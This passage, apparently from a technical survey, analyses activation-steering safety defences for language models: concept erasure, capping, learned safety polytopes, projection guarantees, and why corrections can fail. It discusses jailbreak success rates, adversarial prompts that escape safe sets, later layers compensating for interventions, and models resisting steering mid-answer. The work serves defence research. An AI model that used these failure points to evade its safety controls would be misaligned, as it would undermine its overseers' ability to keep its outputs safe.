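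The results lie on the line x₁ = 0. Euclidean projection onto that line would give the points (0, x₂), with class means (0, −1) and (0, 1), so a linear probe could still detect the concept. LEACE instead moves activations along δ, which cancels the difference between the class means. This is a nearest-point projection under a weighted distance with M = Σ⁻¹, and the formula above is the earlier weighted formula applied to the edge of a half-space.

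*LEACE*'s guarantee applies only to convex losses, so a linear classifier may still predict the concept better than chance. Suppose one class has the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and the other class always has the value 0. Both means are 0, so neither logistic regression nor least squares can improve on a constant prediction. But if the classes are equally common, a rule that assigns values above 0.5 to the first class is right seven times out of eight. The guarantee doesn't cover this because the share of correct answers isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking: even when the class means are equal, a linear score can help tell which of two examples belongs to which class. A nonlinear classifier could separate the two classes in the example perfectly by squaring the value, and *LEACE* offers no guarantee against nonlinear classifiers.

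An experiment with biographies shows another limit. *LEACE* reports erasing gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions from that layer fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158, possibly because erasure equalises the mean activations for men and women over all biographies but not within each profession, a distinction that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* emphasises.

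Later layers may also make an erased concept readable again. *LEACE* therefore describes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer, fitting each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier ones. In a test on LLaMA 7B, scrubbing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on the erased information. Erasing toxicity may cause a similar problem, because a model that can't represent toxicity may struggle to recognise an insult in a user's message.

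### How projection compares with a fixed vector

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes addition, caps and floors as operations on the value v·h, where v has length one. A cap here limits the value from above, so what Lu and colleagues call activation capping is a floor. The table also includes removal and shows the effect of each operation on three activations, with an added amount of −2 and a threshold of 3.

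| Operation | v·h = −1 | v·h = 2 | v·h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add −2v | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cap at 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Floor at 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Remove v | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If v measures toxicity and values up to 3 are acceptable, only the cap corrects the third activation without changing the other two.

LiSeCo bounds the probe score and lets the correction grow as needed. Adding a fixed vector is the best solution when the correction's length is bounded instead. Cheng and Amo Alonso consider corrections no longer than √β, and the one that lowers the probe's toxicity most is √β w/‖w‖ for every activation. A designer who worries most about damaging the text may prefer this bound.

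In the earlier LiSeCo experiments, adding a fixed vector to steer from toxicity towards kindness reduced toxicity but produced long strings of repeated tokens. Perplexity, an automatic measure of how predictable a text is, did not reveal the failure because repeated tokens are easy to predict. This is weak evidence against fixed vectors, because the comparison covered only three layers and three strengths, with the vector added only at the first token. Every setting produced repetition, so all three strengths may have been too high.

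Lu and colleagues had more success adding a fixed vector towards the assistant end, which significantly reduced harmful answers but slightly increased refusals in some models. Anthropic describes capping as similarly effective and says the researchers developed it because constant steering could harm the model's capabilities.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* reports that thresholds with a stronger effect also change more of the model's reasoning. A single half-space also limits only one direction. With the limit x₁ ≤ 3, a prompt can move an activation from (3, 1) to (3, 100) without triggering a correction, so a designer who finds harmful activations there needs a second limit.

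## Learning many limits from labelled examples

LiSeCo and activation capping each limit a single direction per layer. To limit many directions, a designer has to learn those directions and their thresholds from examples. The most cautious approach uses only examples known to be safe.

### Safe examples alone

Lindner, Chen and colleagues studied this approach for constrained decision processes in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023). Suppose a designer has recordings of several drivers who all obey the same limits. The designer doesn't know the limits or each driver's destination, but can measure features such as speed and distance to other cars. For a policy π, let f(π) be the vector of expected feature totals, with later steps counting less. The method assumes that each unknown limit is linear in these totals, φ·f(π) ≤ ξ.

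If two policies π₁ and π₂ meet such a limit, so does a mixture that follows π₁ with probability t and π₂ otherwise, for the same reason that a half-space is convex:

φ·(t f(π₁) + (1 − t) f(π₂)) ≤ tξ + (1 − t)ξ = ξ.

The argument holds even if φ and ξ are unknown, and it extends to mixtures of any number of policies. The feature totals of all possible mixtures form the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex set that contains them. Therefore, every policy whose feature totals lie in the hull is safe.

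Suppose the first feature is time spent speeding and the second is time spent too close to the car ahead. Three safe drivers have totals (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the true limit, unknown to the designer, is that the two totals sum to at most 5. The hull is the triangle with these three corners. A new policy with totals (2, 1.5) is in the triangle, because it equals ¼(1, 1) + ½(3, 1) + ¼(1, 3), so it must be safe. A policy with totals (0, 0) is outside the triangle, although a driver who never speeds and never follows too closely is surely safe. The designer can't infer this from the examples, because the method doesn't assume that a lower total is better.

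The hull is an inner estimate of the safe set, so it contains only safe policies but may miss many others. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed safe without further assumptions, since the hull could itself be the true safe set. For any policy outside the hull, some limits and goals would make all the examples optimal and that policy unsafe.

The convex hull of finitely many examples is a polytope, so a program can convert it into a list of linear limits and then train a new policy within them. The number of these limits may differ from the number of true limits. If the feature totals are averages over sampled episodes, the guarantee is approximate, but a violation larger than a chosen ε is unlikely with enough episodes per policy.

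The first tests used grids of 10 × 10 cells, with limits on how often a program could visit certain cells. Policies trained within the hull stayed safe, including when the goals changed and when the program moved to a grid with different dynamics. Methods that instead tried to infer a reward from the examples did not produce safe policies. One reason is that the best behaviour under a limit may require randomising, whereas a reward without limits always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. In some problems, every reward that fits the examples also makes an unsafe policy optimal.

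In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned limits from left and right turns at an intersection and applied them to driving straight. Every policy the program found in the hull was safe. When the hull was small, the program sometimes found no policy, and the car stood still before the intersection. The program needed about 200 demonstrations to find policies that were both safe and good at reaching their goals.

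One bad example can invalidate the guarantee. If a designer mistakenly includes a driver with totals (9, 1), the hull also contains (5, 1), halfway between (9, 1) and (1, 1), which breaks the limit of 5. The guarantee also depends on the limits being linear in known features. For activations, we don't know the features or whether the limits are linear in them, and the midpoint of two activations doesn't correspond to a coin toss between two texts. The convex hull of activations from safe texts is still a closed convex set, so projection onto it still works, but the points inside it aren't guaranteed to produce safe text.

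### Facets from safe and unsafe examples

Unsafe examples help to locate the boundary of the safe set. Chen and colleagues used examples labelled safe and unsafe to learn their Safety Polytope (SaP). Limiting the number of facets keeps learning manageable, since an arbitrary convex set can take arbitrarily many examples to learn, even in two dimensions (*Learning convex polyhedra with margin*, 2018).

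SaP first passes an activation h through a learned encoder g, which outputs a vector of features z = g(h). The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The purpose is to separate concepts that overlap in the original coordinates. The safe set then consists of all activations whose features satisfy K linear limits,

φₖ·g(h) ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K.

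Training fits the encoder, the directions φₖ and the thresholds ξₖ together, while the language model's weights stay fixed. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the loss as hinge-like, with a margin m and an entropy term. An example's excess over facet k is φₖ·z − ξₖ, which is positive when the example breaks that limit.

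A safe example should satisfy every limit by a margin of at least m, so each excess should be at most −m. Each excess adds max(0, m + excess) to the loss. An unsafe example only has to break one limit by at least m, so its loss depends on the largest excess and is max(0, m − largest excess). Training in effect assigns the example to the facet with that excess, and the example places no constraint on the others.

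For example, suppose there are two features with the limits z₁ ≤ 3 and z₂ ≤ 2, and the margin is 1.

| Features | Label | Excess over z₁ ≤ 3 | Excess over z₂ ≤ 2 | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | safe | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| (2.5, 0) | safe | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| (5, 1) | unsafe | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| (3.5, 1) | unsafe | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1.5) | unsafe | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The second and fourth examples are on the correct side of the boundary, but too close to it. The fifth is unsafe but satisfies both limits. It is assigned to the second facet. Training can reduce its loss by lowering that facet's threshold, rotating the facet or changing the encoder.

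If one or a few facets happen to have the largest excess for most unsafe examples at the start, they could receive most of the training while the others stay where they are. The loss discourages this with a term that favours higher entropy. If pₖ is the share of unsafe examples assigned to facet k, the entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K). It is zero when every example is assigned to one facet and reaches its maximum, log K, when all facets have equal shares. In the table, shares of two thirds and one third give an entropy of 0.64, compared with a maximum of 0.69.

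A further term penalises the sum of the absolute values of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for each activation. This makes it easier for a feature to represent one concept, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The facets that Chen and colleagues obtained did specialise in different kinds of harm, even though they trained without the category labels. In one of their illustrations, a facet responds when a user asks for text containing fabricated claims.

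The margin is measured in excess, not distance. An excess of 1 over a facet corresponds to a distance of 1/‖φₖ‖ in feature space, so a facet with a long direction vector φₖ can meet the margin even when examples lie very close to it. In one polytope that Uehara and colleagues trained, the direction vectors ranged in length from 4.9 to 17.3. A margin of 1 would be a distance of 0.20 for the shortest and 0.06 for the longest. Requiring every φₖ to have length one would make excess equal to distance.

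### The correction and the projection theorem

While the model generates text, SaP checks each activation h against the learned limits. If h breaks any of them, SaP looks for the nearest activation h′ that satisfies them all, measuring distance as the sum of absolute coordinate differences. It approximates h′ by using gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of this distance and the remaining violations.

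The projection theorem no longer applies to the correction under any of these choices. When distance is measured as the sum of absolute differences, an activation can have several nearest points in the safe set, and the correction can increase the distance between activations, even when the safe set is a half-space. This matters more because the other two parts of the method are inexact.

A single coordinate is enough to illustrate the trouble with the solver. Suppose the limit is x ≤ 3, the activation is 5, and gradient descent minimises

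|x − 5| + 2 max(0, x − 3)

with a step size of 0.3. The true minimum is at 3. At 5 the distance term has no slope, so the first step subtracts 0.6 and gives 4.4. Each later step subtracts 0.3, until the sixth reaches 2.9. There the violation is gone and only the distance term has a slope, so the seventh step returns to 3.2. From then on the program alternates between 3.2 and 2.9. If it stops after 100 steps, the result is permitted, but after 99 it isn't. Smaller steps would reduce the error and make the computation longer. With a weight below 1 on the violation, even an exact solver would leave x at 5.

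Gradient descent is also slow. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) timed SaP's correction on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it took about 191 milliseconds per corrected token with 100 steps and 140 milliseconds with only one.

The encoder changes the shape of the safe set itself. If it were only a matrix W and a constant vector c, each limit would become

(Wᵀφₖ)·h ≤ ξₖ − φₖ·c,

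which is a half-space of activations, and the safe set would be an ordinary polytope, for which a standard solver could compute the Euclidean projection. ReLU breaks this equivalence.

Suppose an activation is a single number h and the encoder computes the two features ReLU(h) and ReLU(h − 1). A facet with direction (1, −2) and threshold 0.5 gives the limit

ReLU(h) − 2ReLU(h − 1) ≤ 0.5.

The left side is 0 for h below 0, equals h for h between 0 and 1, and equals h − 2(h − 1) = 2 − h for h above 1. It therefore peaks at 1 when h = 1. The limit permits only h ≤ 0.5 and h ≥ 1.5, so a single flat facet in feature space gives two separate permitted intervals in activation space.

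The activation h = 1 has two nearest permitted points, 0.5 and 1.5, so the projection isn't defined there. Nearby, 0.99 goes to 0.5 and 1.01 goes to 1.5, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 1. The projection therefore loses both properties that the theorem guarantees, a unique result and no jumps. At least one nearest point still exists, because the encoder is continuous and so the safe set is closed.

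Projecting the features instead of the activation doesn't help. At h = 1 the features are (1, 0), and the nearest point of the half-space in feature space is (0.9, 0.2). But no activation has these features, because the second feature is zero whenever the first is 0.9. The later layers of the model take an activation as input, so the program would have to find one whose features are close to (0.9, 0.2), and that activation's features might break the limit again.

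ReLU can also prevent gradient descent from correcting a violation. If a limit requires ReLU(h) ≥ 1 and the activation h is −2, small changes to h leave ReLU(h) at zero. The gradient of the violation is therefore zero, so gradient descent never moves h towards the permitted values of 1 or more.

A designer could restore convexity by requiring every coefficient of φₖ to be non-negative. Each feature ReLU(w·h + c) is a convex function of h, and so is any sum of such functions with non-negative weights. The activations at which a convex function stays below a threshold form a convex set. This requirement would exclude the two-interval example, which needed the coefficient −2. It would also rule out limits in which one feature compensates for another, such as a limit that permits a description of a weapon when a second feature indicates that the text is fiction. Even with a convex safe set, the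 designer would have to change the distance and the solver before the theorem applied.

### What SaP achieved against attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, three language models that had already had safety training. They used nine methods of producing adversarial prompts, including plain harmful requests, prompts written by people, and automated searches for text that makes a model comply. They measured the ASR and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. SaP reduced the ASR and maintained performance on standard tasks.

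The defence's effect on unfamiliar requests is less certain. When Tran and colleagues retested SaP on harmful behaviours absent from its training data, the ASR fell from 51.2% to 23.9% on Ministral and from 23.9% to 5.4% on Qwen, but rose from 6.1% to 6.9% on Llama. MMLU accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points on all three models.

A model can score well on MMLU even if its corrected text is unreadable, because ordinary exam questions may never trigger a correction and require only a letter as an answer. Chen and colleagues found that steering Ministral-8B produced incoherent outputs, so unreadable text may account for part of the drop in harmful answers, as it may for LiSeCo on Mistral. A user whose harmless question happened to trigger a facet would also receive incoherent text.

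Chen and colleagues also compared the polytope with other classifiers, which separated safe from unsafe examples with similar accuracy but defended the models less well when used for steering. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example lies, but steering uses gradient descent, so it also depends on how the classifier's value changes away from the boundary.

Two equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how well they guide a correction. For example, one classifier of a single number x might compute the excess x − 3, and another the probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 3))). With a probability threshold of one half, both classify x as unsafe exactly when it exceeds 3. At x = 5, the slope of the excess is 1, but the slope of the probability is about 0.00000002, so gradient descent on the probability barely changes x. This may not be why the baselines did worse.

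### How many facets are enough?

Chen and colleagues tried between 1 and 60 facets on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for 14 categories of harm. According to Uehara and colleagues, the defence stopped improving at around 20 to 30 facets, and classification accuracy levelled off at around 30 to 40. These figures are for a single polytope that covers all the categories.

Uehara and colleagues instead trained a separate polytope for each category. On Qwen2-1.5B, with facets initialised in random directions, the number of facets that gave the highest accuracy ranged from 5 to 25 depending on the category. Many of the facets were redundant. For discrimination and violence, for example, as the number of facets increased, the number of limits that a typical unsafe example broke grew in proportion, while accuracy stayed about the same. The extra facets evidently pointed in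 much the same directions as the earlier ones.

To avoid the redundancy, they replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder. This has the same kind of encoder, a matrix followed by ReLU, plus a decoder that tries to reconstruct the activation from the features. Training minimises

‖decoded features − h‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute features),

so the features have to retain most of the activation while few of them are active at once. SaP's encoder has the sparsity penalty but no reconstruction term, so it may discard anything that doesn't help to separate the labels. The autoencoder had 16,384 features.

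A program then clustered the unsafe examples by their features. Each cluster's centre set the starting direction of one facet, and the smallest value along that direction among the cluster's members set the facet's threshold. Training continued from these values. Two facets were the best choice in 12 of 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B and in 10 of 14 on Qwen2-1.5B.

The program chose the number of facets by silhouette score, not accuracy. It tried up to ten clusters and kept the number with the highest score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the next one. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so the procedure can't return fewer than two, and one facet might have done as well. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B also had no result for sexually explicit content, so the count is 12 of the 13 categories with a result.

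On that model, the polytopes classified between 95% and 99% of examples correctly, but Uehara and colleagues had no runs with random starting directions for comparison. They did have such runs on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, where the autoencoder version was less accurate than the best random version in 9 of 14 categories, more accurate in 4 and equal in 1. Most differences were small, but for child abuse the random version reached 93.1% accuracy with five facets, while the autoencoder version reached 83.3% with two. The random version had the advantage of a search over many facet counts, which the autoencoder version is meant to make unnecessary.

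Two facets per category is consistent with the 20 to 30 facets that Chen and colleagues needed, since fourteen categories with two facets each make 28. Uehara and colleagues used 36 facets when they combined all the categories in one model. The saving is mainly in the search for the right number of facets, and in applications that only need to check one or two kinds of harm.

Their study tested classification, and left steering and adversarial attacks to future work. The nearest thing to a practical test was a comparison on 482 prompts to Qwen2-1.5B, with the polytope as a filter:

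| Defence | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| Polytope as a filter | 84.1% | 89.3% |

The filter blocked 1.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts, but also 7.2 points more of the helpful ones. The check took only 0.18 milliseconds. A projection might interfere less with the helpful prompts, but nobody has tested this with the two-facet polytopes.

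### Limits shaped like cones

Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing each flat facet with a cone. Each cone has a tip a, a unit vector along its axis and an angle α. A feature vector z counts as unsafe if the vector from a to z makes an angle smaller than α with the axis of any cone, and safe if z lies outside all the cones. At α = 90° the cone fills a half-space, so its boundary is an ordinary flat facet. A smaller angle encloses a narrower group of unsafe examples and leaves more room for safe ones.

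The safe set is the outside of the cones, and it isn't convex when α is below 90°. Take a cone in the plane with its tip at (0, 0), its axis along (1, 0) and α = 45°. The points (2, 3) and (2, −3) are outside the cone, but their midpoint, (2, 0), is inside. The nearest points on the cone's edge are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both √2 away, so a program correcting (2, 0) would have to choose between them.

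In the combined model with 36 limits, cones classified 95.6% of the test examples correctly, compared with 94.0% for flat facets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the cones used directions of length one and the flat facets did not. Uehara and colleagues attribute the flat facets' lower accuracy to the unequal lengths of their directions. Nine of the 36 cones widened to 90° during training and so became flat facets, but 25 stayed below 78°. A filter only checks which side of the boundary an activation is on, so the small gain in accuracy may justify using cones. For a correction, cones would remove the guarantee of a unique nearest point, even with an exact solver and Euclidean distance.

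## From a permitted activation to acceptable behaviour

Even a well-learned safe set C limits only activations, while users see text. A guarantee about the text holds only if three statements are all true.

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The corrected activation lies in C. | The projection theorem, if C is nonempty, closed and convex and the program computes the projection exactly |
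| Every activation in C leads through the remaining layers to an acceptable token. | Tests on examples; otherwise an assumption |
| Acceptable tokens add up to an acceptable answer. | An assumption, false for some answers |

A poison recipe made of individually ordinary sentences is a counterexample to the statement about answers. LiSeCo's proof assumes the statement about tokens without proof, so its threshold p bounds a probe's score, not the toxicity of the text. This assumption is also very strong. It requires an activation in C to lead to an acceptable token in every context, because the later layers read the earlier positions as well as the corrected one.

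Tran and colleagues, whose BarrierSteer replaces SaP's flat limits with curved ones, say it gives no worst-case guarantee for text. Such a guarantee would require the classifier's safe set to match textual safety for all possible prompts and answers. Their data are finite, and even when the classifier labels an activation safe, the later layers and the sampling of tokens can still produce unsafe text. BarrierSteer also doesn't guarantee that the corrected activation lies in C, because its single correction step can stop short of the boundary.

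The labels contribute to this gap between activations and text. Tran and colleagues label each response as a whole, and every activation in it gets that label. If an unsafe response opens with a harmless sentence, the activations from that sentence are labelled unsafe too. For each of four models, about 2.75 million labelled activations came from 320 harmful behaviours, which cover a small number of topics.

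### Activations that no prompt produces

A half-space is unbounded, so it contains activations far larger than any that a prompt produces. For example, the limit x₁ ≤ 3 permits (−1,000,000, 0). To prove the statement about tokens for all of C, a designer would have to verify the later layers on such points too, and for a half-space the statement is usually false.

In most current transformers, a layer computes its update from a copy of the activation rescaled to a roughly standard length. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that such a layer is surjective, meaning that for every vector y, some activation x gives y as the output.

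A short argument shows why. The rescaled vector has a limited length, so the update can't be longer than some fixed number M. An activation x gives the output y when x + update(x) = y, or equivalently when

x = y − update(x).

The right-hand side is always within M of y, so the map from x to y − update(x) sends the ball of radius M around y into itself. The map is also continuous, because software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the x we need.

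The same reasoning applies to a stack of layers, with M as the sum of their bounds and the earlier positions held fixed. Suppose the final activation (−1, 4) makes a harmful word the most probable token, and the remaining layers can add a vector of length at most 50. The model rescales the final activation before it computes the scores, so (−100, 400) favours the same word. The remaining layers turn some activation within 50 of (−100, 400) into exactly (−100, 400). That earlier activation has a first coordinate of at most −50, so the limit x₁ ≤ 3 permits it. The same argument works for any limit a·x ≤ b, provided that some final activation y that favours the word has a·y < 0.

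Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their theorem doesn't show that anyone can find such inputs with a feasible amount of computation. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so prompts reach only some activations. A designer therefore needs the statement about tokens to hold only for the projections of those activations, since the method can produce no others. No simple description of that set is available. Limiting the distance from the training activations makes C bounded and removes the extreme points, but it leaves many untested points nearby.

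### How far a tested example extends

Suppose tests show that the activation z leads to an acceptable token. How near another activation must be to share that result depends on how much the remaining layers can enlarge the difference between the two. A map is L-Lipschitz if it never multiplies the distance between two points by more than L. A nonexpansive map, such as projection onto C, is 1-Lipschitz. A layer that adds an update to its input is 2-Lipschitz if the update is 1-Lipschitz, because the difference between two inputs and the difference between their updates can point the same way and add up.

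Let the margin m be the distance that the final activation can move before the token stops being acceptable. If k layers remain, with constants L₁ to L_k, two activations at distance r lead to final activations at most L₁L₂…L_k r apart. The token is therefore sure to stay acceptable within the radius

r = m / (L₁L₂…L_k).

If the margin is 1 and each of ten layers can double a difference, then r = 1/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. A designer relying on this bound would need a tested example within 0.001 of every activation the method can produce.

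The bound is calculated as if every layer enlarged the same difference as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound allows a factor of 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged. The true radius may therefore be much larger than the formula gives.

Networks can be trained to have small constants, but they perform worse. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a 145-million-parameter transformer with a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline required raising the upper bound on the constant to 10²⁶⁴. With a margin of 1, the guaranteed radius would be 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the guarantee covers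 only the tested activation.

### Measured responses to a push

Measured behaviour is less extreme than the worst case. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compared a layer's derivatives at different activations that inputs produce and found them strongly correlated, so a single matrix describes fairly well how a given layer passes on a small change.

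Skifstad and colleagues use these matrices to choose the corrections at all layers together, instead of one layer at a time as LiSeCo does. Their method comes with a bound on the error in the feature it tracks, but this bound covers only activations.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, looks at the effect of a push through all the remaining layers. If a program adds α times a direction to an activation, the loss on the next token changes by approximately

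gα + ½cα² + ⅙tα³,

where g, c and t are the first three derivatives along the direction. The effect is close to proportional as long as the last two terms are small compared with the first. The post sets the limit at half the size of the first term, which gives the equation ½|c|α + ⅙|t|α² = ½|g|. With g = 1, c = 2 and t = 0, proportionality holds up to α = 0.5.

The tests covered eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding a direction. At α = 1, which appears to be the usual strength, proportionality failed on 92% of inputs for the median combination of model, layer and method. The correlation between the predicted and measured ranges was between 0.49 and 0.80.

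These results are compatible with near-linear layers, because small deviations from linearity can build up over many layers and a push can move an activation away from those that inputs produce. An intervention can still work when its effect is no longer proportional to its strength. For removing dangerous knowledge from a model, the strength set by the formula did worse than the standard strength, which lay well outside the proportional range. A projection moves an activation by its distance to C. Ordinary prompts may need only short corrections with predictable effects, but an adversarial prompt can put the activation far outside C, where the effect of the correction is hardest to predict.

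### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also weaken a correction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off single attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most probable token.

Rescaling is one way a later layer can weaken the effect of a projection. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures toxicity, and a program projects (5, 4) onto the set x₁ ≤ 3, which gives (3, 4). This reduces the first coordinate by 40%. The next layer then divides the activation by its length (leaving out other details of the normalisation). The projection also reduced the length, from 6.4 to 5, so the rescaled first coordinate is 0.60 instead of the 0.78 it would have been without the projection, a drop of only 23%.

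*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that such rescaling can make up for around 30% of the direct effect lost by removing an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). This estimate is an average over noisy data, with values limited to between 0 and 100%.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components don't react to an intervention at all. On their account, some components always oppose the signal, and removing the signal removes the opposition too. They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal λ in these neurons from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it carries no information about the verdict, to −1, the value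 for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component to the verdict closely followed a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

in which "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so those components opposed the signal, although Ahmad and colleagues caution that this proportion reflects how they chose the components. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and λ = −½, which the researchers had left out of the fit. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The 4.5% figure doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure, because the two are shares of different quantities in different models.

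If the account also holds for toxicity, compensation is easier to allow for. Suppose a toxicity signal of strength s reaches the output directly, while a later neuron subtracts 0.4s, leaving 0.6s. A cap that lowers s from 5 to 3 then lowers the result from 3 to 1.8, a drop of 1.2 instead of 2. A designer could measure the fraction that remains, here 0.6, and tighten the cap to compensate. The response was linear only for signals between λ = −1 and λ = 1, and it levelled off below λ = −1, so a large correction might need a separate measurement.

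A model can also undo an intervention through the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the user's topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and went back to the topic while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often. The recovery was welcome here, but McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same behaviour could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer.

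### Permitted now, impossible to keep within the limit

A state can be acceptable on its own and still lead unavoidably to one that isn't. Suppose a car must not pass position 10. At each step the driver can reduce the speed by 1, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. At position 8 and speed 3, the car is within the limit but can no longer stay within it. Even with full braking, it moves to position 10 at speed 2 and then to position 11 at speed 1.

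A set is forward invariant if a process that starts in it stays in it at every later step. The set of states with position at most 10 isn't forward invariant, even with full braking. From a whole-number speed v, the car needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 units to stop, so the driver can stay within the limit exactly when

position + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 10.

Control theorists call the set of such states the viability kernel of the original set. A car at position 7 with speed 3 is in the kernel, because it moves to 9, then to 10, and stops. At position 8 with the same speed it is outside, because it would stop at 11.

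For a process that runs continuously, Nagumo's condition of 1942 makes it possible to test invariance at the boundary alone. Let f(x) be the velocity of the state x. A closed set is forward invariant exactly when the velocity never points out of the set at any boundary point, provided that each starting state determines a single path. For the half-space a·x ≤ b, this means

a·f(x) ≤ 0 wherever a·x = b.

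For a polytope, the inequality must hold for every active limit.

The car's state is its position and its speed v. In continuous time with full braking, the position changes at rate v and the speed at rate −1, so f = (v, −1). The limit on position has direction a = (1, 0), so a·f = v. This is positive while the car is moving, so the condition fails. Braking harder doesn't help, because it changes the speed at once but the position only later.

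In continuous time the stopping distance is v²/2, which suggests the smaller set position + v²/2 ≤ 10. The outward direction at its edge is (1, v). Under full braking, (position, v) changes at the rate (v, −1), and (1, v)·(v, −1) = v − v = 0. The state therefore moves along the edge, so a car that starts in the smaller set and brakes fully at the edge stays in the set.

A language model's state changes in discrete steps, one token at a time, so it can cross the boundary of C without landing on it. Invariance therefore requires every state reachable in the next step to lie in C, whichever token the program draws. Projection achieves this easily for activations because a program can overwrite them, unlike the position of a car. But the state also includes the text written so far, and the program can't take back a token once a user has read it.

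### Half-written answers

The car at position 8 corresponds to an answer that contains nothing harmful yet but will probably continue harmfully, such as "Of course. Step 1:" after a request for a poison recipe. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can stop or refuse at any token. An acceptable ending therefore nearly always exists, and what matters is how likely the model is to produce one.

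*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies this idea to activations. It defines a backward reachable tube, the set of prompts and partial answers from which the model inevitably goes on to a harmful continuation. If ℓ(z) is a classifier's score for the activation z, with low scores for harmful text, the paper rates the activation at token t by the lowest score from there to the end of the answer:

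J(z_t) = the minimum of ℓ(z_t), ℓ(z_{t+1}), …, ℓ(z_T).

If the scores in an answer are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, the classifier's score is acceptable at the first token, but J is already −0.3 there. A limit on J would therefore trigger a correction earlier than a limit on ℓ. While the model is writing, the later scores don't exist yet, so a program has to predict J, and the prediction can be wrong. A set based on J also describes how the model behaves without corrections. Once a program intervenes, the same partial answer may end differently.

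A related choice is whether later text can repair a harmful beginning. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every continuation of a harmful partial answer is also harmful. This suits instructions for a weapon, which a closing disclaimer doesn't make harmless, but it suits falsehoods less well, because "Vaccines cause autism" might continue with "is a claim that large studies have refuted".

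### Bounds on the answer itself

Instead of proving each of the three statements, a designer can bound the probability of a harmful answer directly. The simplest way is to draw answers and count the harmful ones. If n independent answers to a prompt are all harmless, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the probability of harm,

1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

with confidence 1 − α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and a bound of 0.001 requires about 3,700 harmless answers.

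Nazeri and colleagues add a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, and this bound is certain, not just probable. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. A program searches part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers the program missed would only add to the total.

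To find harmful branches quickly, the program favours partial answers whose activations point in the direction from the average harmless example to the average harmful one. If this direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the lower bound is weaker but still correct. A projection along the same direction, however, may then fail to prevent harmful behaviour.

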